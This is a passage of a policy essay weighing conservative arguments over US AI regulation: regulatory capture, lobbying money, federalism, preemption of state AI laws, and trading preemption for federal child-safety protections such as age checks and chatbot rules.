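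Free-market conservatives reasonably reply that regulation often protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost $10 million for each new model. A company with Anthropic's revenue would spend about one dollar in every 6,500 on each round of tests, while a startup with revenue of $20 million would have to spend half. The large company might well support the law because it would burden smaller competitors more, and populists who backed it would have helped to build the monopoly they feared.

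Sacks thinks this is Anthropic's plan. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. By August 2026 Sacks was warning that a federal AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He predicted that long waits for approval would handicap the United States against China.

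Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies or less capable models. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, imposes its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startup in the example would pay nothing. Larger companies would still have some advantage. A company just over the threshold would spend 2 percent of its revenue on the same $10 million test, about 130 times the share Anthropic would spend. Exemptions therefore protect the smallest companies better than the mid-sized ones, which are more likely to challenge the leaders soon.

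Kahn compares AI companies to restaurants. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is partly fair, but opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a leading AI model, so a modest extra cost could matter more in an industry with only a few serious competitors.

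The fight over Trump's order only partly fits Sacks's theory. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leaders, wanted the testing, as he would expect. But Zuckerberg and Musk oppose it, and their companies are not small competitors. Those companies could easily have paid for the tests, so the two men must have objected to something else, perhaps delay or government control.

### Who pays for the AI debate

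Sacks also makes an argument about money that closely resembles the one in Schweppe's 2021 letter. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. He blamed billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favor strict AI regulation.

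In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Brad Carson, who warns that preemption would repeat Section 230, helped found the group. In July it announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. In September, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing other organizations that warn about AI.

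Humans First, the group behind the May letter, has drawn similar scrutiny. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* looks at its links to effective altruism and quotes a report claiming that the wider movement hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover".

Conservatives should know about these connections. But Hot Air's answer to Schweppe also applies here, because taking money from people who fear AI doesn't show that a group is insincere. Even a billion dollars of such funding wouldn't explain why so many parents worry about chatbots.

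Populists can also point to the money behind the opposition to state AI laws. By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing a campaign against state AI rules, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Weeks earlier, the Senate had rejected the ten-year moratorium, which Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) described as an industry priority. In March 2026, Innovation Council Action, a group with strong ties to the Trump administration, said it would spend at least $100 million that year, partly to promote the White House's plan to block state laws, according to a New York Times article that Currier (2026) quotes. In June, Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin to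 meet Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies lobbying for preemption.

If AI regulation mainly helped large companies, it would be strange for so many of them to spend so much to block it. This is a good answer to the broad version of Sacks's argument, but a company can oppose fifty state laws and still want one federal law that suits it. Anthropic's spending doesn't clearly support either side.

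Schweppe has not publicly answered Sacks on regulatory capture, though his worry about compliance costs for upstarts suggests he may partly agree. He could ask for AI rules that bind only the largest companies, as he did with the speech rules in his 2020 plan, but he hasn't proposed that.

It is also unclear whether APP takes money from AI companies or AI safety groups. Its political action committee has to disclose its donors, but federal law doesn't require the nonprofit to disclose its donors publicly. By the standard Schweppe set in 2021, congressional staff should ask APP about this funding before meeting with it about AI.

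## Federalism and the case for one national rule

Unlike many conservatives, Schweppe does not oppose preemption on grounds of federalism, the division of power between the US national government and the states. In his March 2026 article on the White House framework, he does not claim that states have a right to set their own AI rules, and he worries about giving control of AI to "left-wing whack jobs in California". On this question he is closer to the White House than to many conservatives who share his distrust of Big Tech.

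### The argument for leaving AI to the states

Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the federalist argument in the Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence*. He wants states to be "laboratories of democracy" that try different rules, and he thinks the government closest to voters is the most accountable to them. If Texans or Floridians want guardrails on AI, he argues, their leaders shouldn't need Washington's permission or have to wait for Congress to decide.

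The point about waiting has the best evidence. Congress has passed very little on AI, while state lawmakers introduced hundreds of online child safety bills across 27 states in the first half of 2026 (Thayer, 2026, *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who works on children's online safety, calls the states "way more nimble" in responding to parents (Mitchell, 2026, *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*).

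Three Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, had spoken out against preemption by December 2025, according to Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025). Boondoggle's *The Bipartisan State Hatred of Trump's AI Preemption Push* quotes a letter in which 14 Texas state senators from both parties asked their US senators to oppose preemption "in the spirit of federalism". Daniel Cochrane, then at the Heritage Foundation, told The Daily Signal that states are the "first and best line of defense against Big Tech". Unlike Haskins's argument, Cochrane's would be much weaker if Congress built a better defense.

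Colorado offers a test of the idea that states can serve as laboratories for policy. In 2024 it passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), opponents challenged the law in court, and by April 2026 enforcement was on hold and a narrower replacement was advancing. So a state can retreat from a law that its critics consider excessive without Congress forcing it to. But the original law never took effect, so nobody learned whether it would have reduced discrimination or driven companies away.

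Haskins goes too far when he writes that nothing in the Constitution lets Congress impose a blanket ban on state regulation of a new technology. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, as he concedes later in the same article, and valid federal law overrides state law.

A better constitutional argument comes from *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The Court reasoned that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell state legislatures what laws to pass. A moratorium that sets no federal rule somewhat resembles the betting law. Its defenders could reply that it gives AI companies a federal right to operate free of state rules, much as Congress gave airlines when it deregulated fares in 1978. A federal ceiling that puts real duties on companies would be much safer in court.

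### The argument for one rule

Supporters of a national rule also appeal to the founders. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that the founders had settled the matter when they replaced the Articles of Confederation, under which states obstructed each other's trade. He warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, also testified at the hearing, titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?"

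Supporters of one national rule argue that AI is interstate commerce. A company trains a model in one state and sells it in all the others, so Congress should set the rules. States have introduced more than a thousand AI bills in a single year, and supporters say a startup can't follow them all. Worse, they say, a large state can in effect write the rules for everyone else, so Texans end up with a product designed to satisfy California legislators they can't vote out.

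Counting bills exaggerates the problem because most bills never become law. States enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, and many covered matters such as political deepfakes or state agencies' own use of AI.

The complaint about California is more serious, because AI companies can't count on courts to stop a large state from shaping products nationwide. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

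California's influence on other states depends on what it regulates. A company can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so a California law on how developers train or test models also affects Texans. Age checks can vary by state. Pornhub has blocked users in Texas and several other states rather than check their ages, but stayed open elsewhere. A chatbot company could likewise ask for parental consent in one state and not in another.

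This distinction fits the historical pattern that the Carnegie Endowment describes. Preemption has usually been justified only when state laws differed and the industry formed a national market, in which economies of scale outweighed the benefits of local choice. Training large models probably meets that test, but the rules social conservatives care about most, those on children's use of chatbots, probably don't.

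Some supporters of preemption want less than their slogans suggest. The coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity calls for temporary preemption of certain state AI laws. That is easier to defend than the ten-year moratorium, though much depends on which laws would be preempted. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws under Trump's December 2025 order, but it still had not published its list in June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

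### Can a company obey two states at once?

A patchwork is expensive when state laws differ and impossible to obey when they conflict. Supporters of preemption tend to run the two together.

Suppose a company sells a model that scores job applicants. State A requires it to adjust the scores until men and women are recommended at equal rates. State B forbids any adjustment by sex. The company could sell a different version in each state, at some cost. But if a woman in State A applies for a remote job with an employer in State B, and both laws cover her application, the company can't comply with both. Congress or a court would have to resolve the conflict.

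No two enacted state AI laws seem to put a company in that position. Colorado and Texas came fairly close. Colorado's original law covered automated decisions that produced unequal results, even without intent. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids building AI with the intent to discriminate, and under it unequal results alone don't prove that intent. But Texas didn't forbid the precautions that Colorado required, so a company could have taken them in both states.

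Deadlines for reporting safety incidents illustrate the more ordinary burden of differing state laws. California's SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days after identifying a critical incident to report it, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. A developer can obey both laws by reporting to both states within 72 hours, though its lawyers will have to check two definitions of an incident. If thirty more states passed similar laws, the lawyers would have more work, but the company could still comply.

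*The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* (2026), from the Family Online Safety Institute, makes a similar complaint about a Florida bill to require parental consent before minors use companion chatbots. The paper argues that a separate consent system for each state creates "compliance fragmentation". This does burden companies, although one that has built a consent system for Florida can probably reuse most of it in Georgia.

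If the problem is cost, there are ways to reduce it without overriding the states. Haskins points to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business transactions that states adopted voluntarily. This approach worked, but it took until the late 1960s for nearly every state to adopt a code published in 1952, which is far too slow for AI.

OpenAI has tried a faster route to AI rules, going state by state. Its chief strategist, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism", according to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Meanwhile, the company's president helps fund a political group that wants to preempt state laws. OpenAI evidently finds the states manageable, even if it would rather have one national rule.

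### Pressure on Republican states

In worrying about California, Schweppe assumes that preemption would mainly stop Democratic states. David Sacks encouraged that impression when Trump signed the December order. Sacks called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York, according to Insurance Journal (2025). All three states had Democratic governors.

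The administration opposed Republican bills as well. In February 2026 the White House sent Utah's Senate leadership a memo opposing the AI Transparency Act, a bill from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required the largest developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) refers to leaked stories that Sacks called lawmakers in Utah and Florida to try to stop child safety legislation on AI. The evidence for the calls is weaker than for the memo, because the federation campaigns against preemption and its account is secondhand.

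Fiefia has continued to argue his position. In early December 2026, he debated preemption with a privacy advocate and Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Lobbying a legislature is much milder than suing a state, and Utah's lawmakers were free to ignore the memo. But the memo is hard to explain as a defense against left-wing regulation, because Utah is one of the most Republican states and Fiefia's bill provided for transparency and protections for children. A conservative who accepts broad preemption to stop California should expect to lose some of Utah's laws too.

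Some populists tried to prevent this by sending the White House two alternatives days before Trump signed the order, Axios reported. One would have targeted only "woke state AI laws", those that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic. The other would have made the National Governors Association a co-chair of a working group on AI policy. Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation called it "extreme" to strike down every state law because of "a few bad apples", but Trump signed a broader order than the populists had proposed.

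### State authority or stronger protections?

Populists who defend the states against preemption also ask Congress for national laws. These positions can be consistent, because someone can want a federal floor and still oppose a federal ceiling, as Houchin does. According to Mitchell, Blackburn's bill sets a floor for child safety, while the White House framework sets a ceiling.

Schweppe can't use this defense, because he welcomed the framework. He also can't fairly be accused of abandoning a principle, since his 2020 plan for Section 230 already relied on Congress and two federal agencies. *Congress Should Pass a Federal Age Verification Law This Year* (Schweppe, 2026) called for national age checks on 4 March 2026, sixteen days before the White House released its framework. In April, American Principles Project (APP) urged Congress to pass the GUARD Act's federal rules for chatbots "swiftly".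 He and APP seem to care much more about whether children are protected than about which government protects them.

That is a reasonable position, and parents may well agree with it, but it means Schweppe gives up an argument that Haskins keeps. If Congress offered strong protections for children today and a later Congress weakened them, Haskins could object that states should never have lost their power to act. Schweppe would have to bargain with Congress again, with less to offer.

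Free-market conservatives also have a consistency problem, because they often want states to compete on taxes and regulation but prefer a single national rule for AI. Their best answer is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. That argument is strong for rules on model training but weaker for a Utah rule about a Utah teenager's chatbot.

### Preemption as a bargain

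Some conservatives fall between the two camps and would accept preemption on the right terms. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), the defeat of the moratorium produced a consensus against preempting state laws without a national framework. That consensus did not settle what the framework should contain.

Joel Thayer, who runs the Digital Progress Institute, argues that the more state law Congress displaces, the more protection it should provide in return. A federal floor takes nothing from the states, so modest national rules are enough. His preferred option is conflict preemption, which displaces only state laws that directly interfere with federal law. Field preemption displaces nearly all state law on a subject, and Thayer would accept it only with a long list of federal protections.

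In the earlier example, a state requires parental consent for chatbot users under 16 and a federal rule requires it under 13. Field preemption would almost certainly end the state rule. Under conflict preemption it might survive, because a company can obey both laws by requiring consent for all users under 16. But courts also strike down state laws that obstruct a federal law's purpose, so the state would lose if a judge decided that Congress chose 13 to keep chatbots open to older teenagers. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by specifying in the statute which state laws survive.

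Schweppe's published terms are lower than Thayer's price for field preemption, and also lower than the conditions Blackburn has called her red lines.

| Federal protection | Schweppe's terms | Blackburn's red lines | Thayer's price for field preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks on pornography sites (SCREEN Act) | Required | Not listed | Required |
| App store age checks or parental consent (App Store Accountability Act) | Required | Not listed | Required |
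| Platforms' duty of care toward children (Kids Online Safety Act) | Not listed | Required | Required |
| Chatbots | "Some level" of protection for children | GUARD Act | GUARD Act, with a right to sue chatbot companies |

The largest gap is the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Age checks control who can use a product, while a duty of care also covers how the product affects teenagers who are allowed to use it. Schweppe approves of Blackburn's effort to add her version of the Kids Online Safety Act to the package, but he doesn't make his support depend on its inclusion. His phrase about chatbots is also vague enough that a weak parental control setting might satisfy it.

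Schweppe had political reasons to ask for less. In polling he cites, 81 percent of voters favored the SCREEN Act and 83 percent favored the App Store Accountability Act, and a House committee had just approved similar provisions. The industry also wanted a deal. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-AI group Build American AI, told Mitchell that child protections were the only way to get child safety advocates to support preemption. That suggests Schweppe's side had considerable leverage and could have held out for more.

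Free-market critics object to trading preemption for child safety rules. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that child safety bills should pass or fail on their own merits, and that courts would probably block the GUARD Act's age checks. There is some evidence for the first argument. By July 2026 the House had passed a child safety package that required age checks for sexually explicit content and, according to Thayer, largely left states free to go further. The package hadn't become law, and it lacked the app store checks that Schweppe also wanted. Its passage still suggests that he may not have needed to offer preemption to get age checks on pornography sites through the House.

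By late November, Congress was weighing a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under a floor, Schweppe could get national age checks while Utah kept the power to pass stricter rules for chatbots. California would also keep that power, which he would presumably like less.
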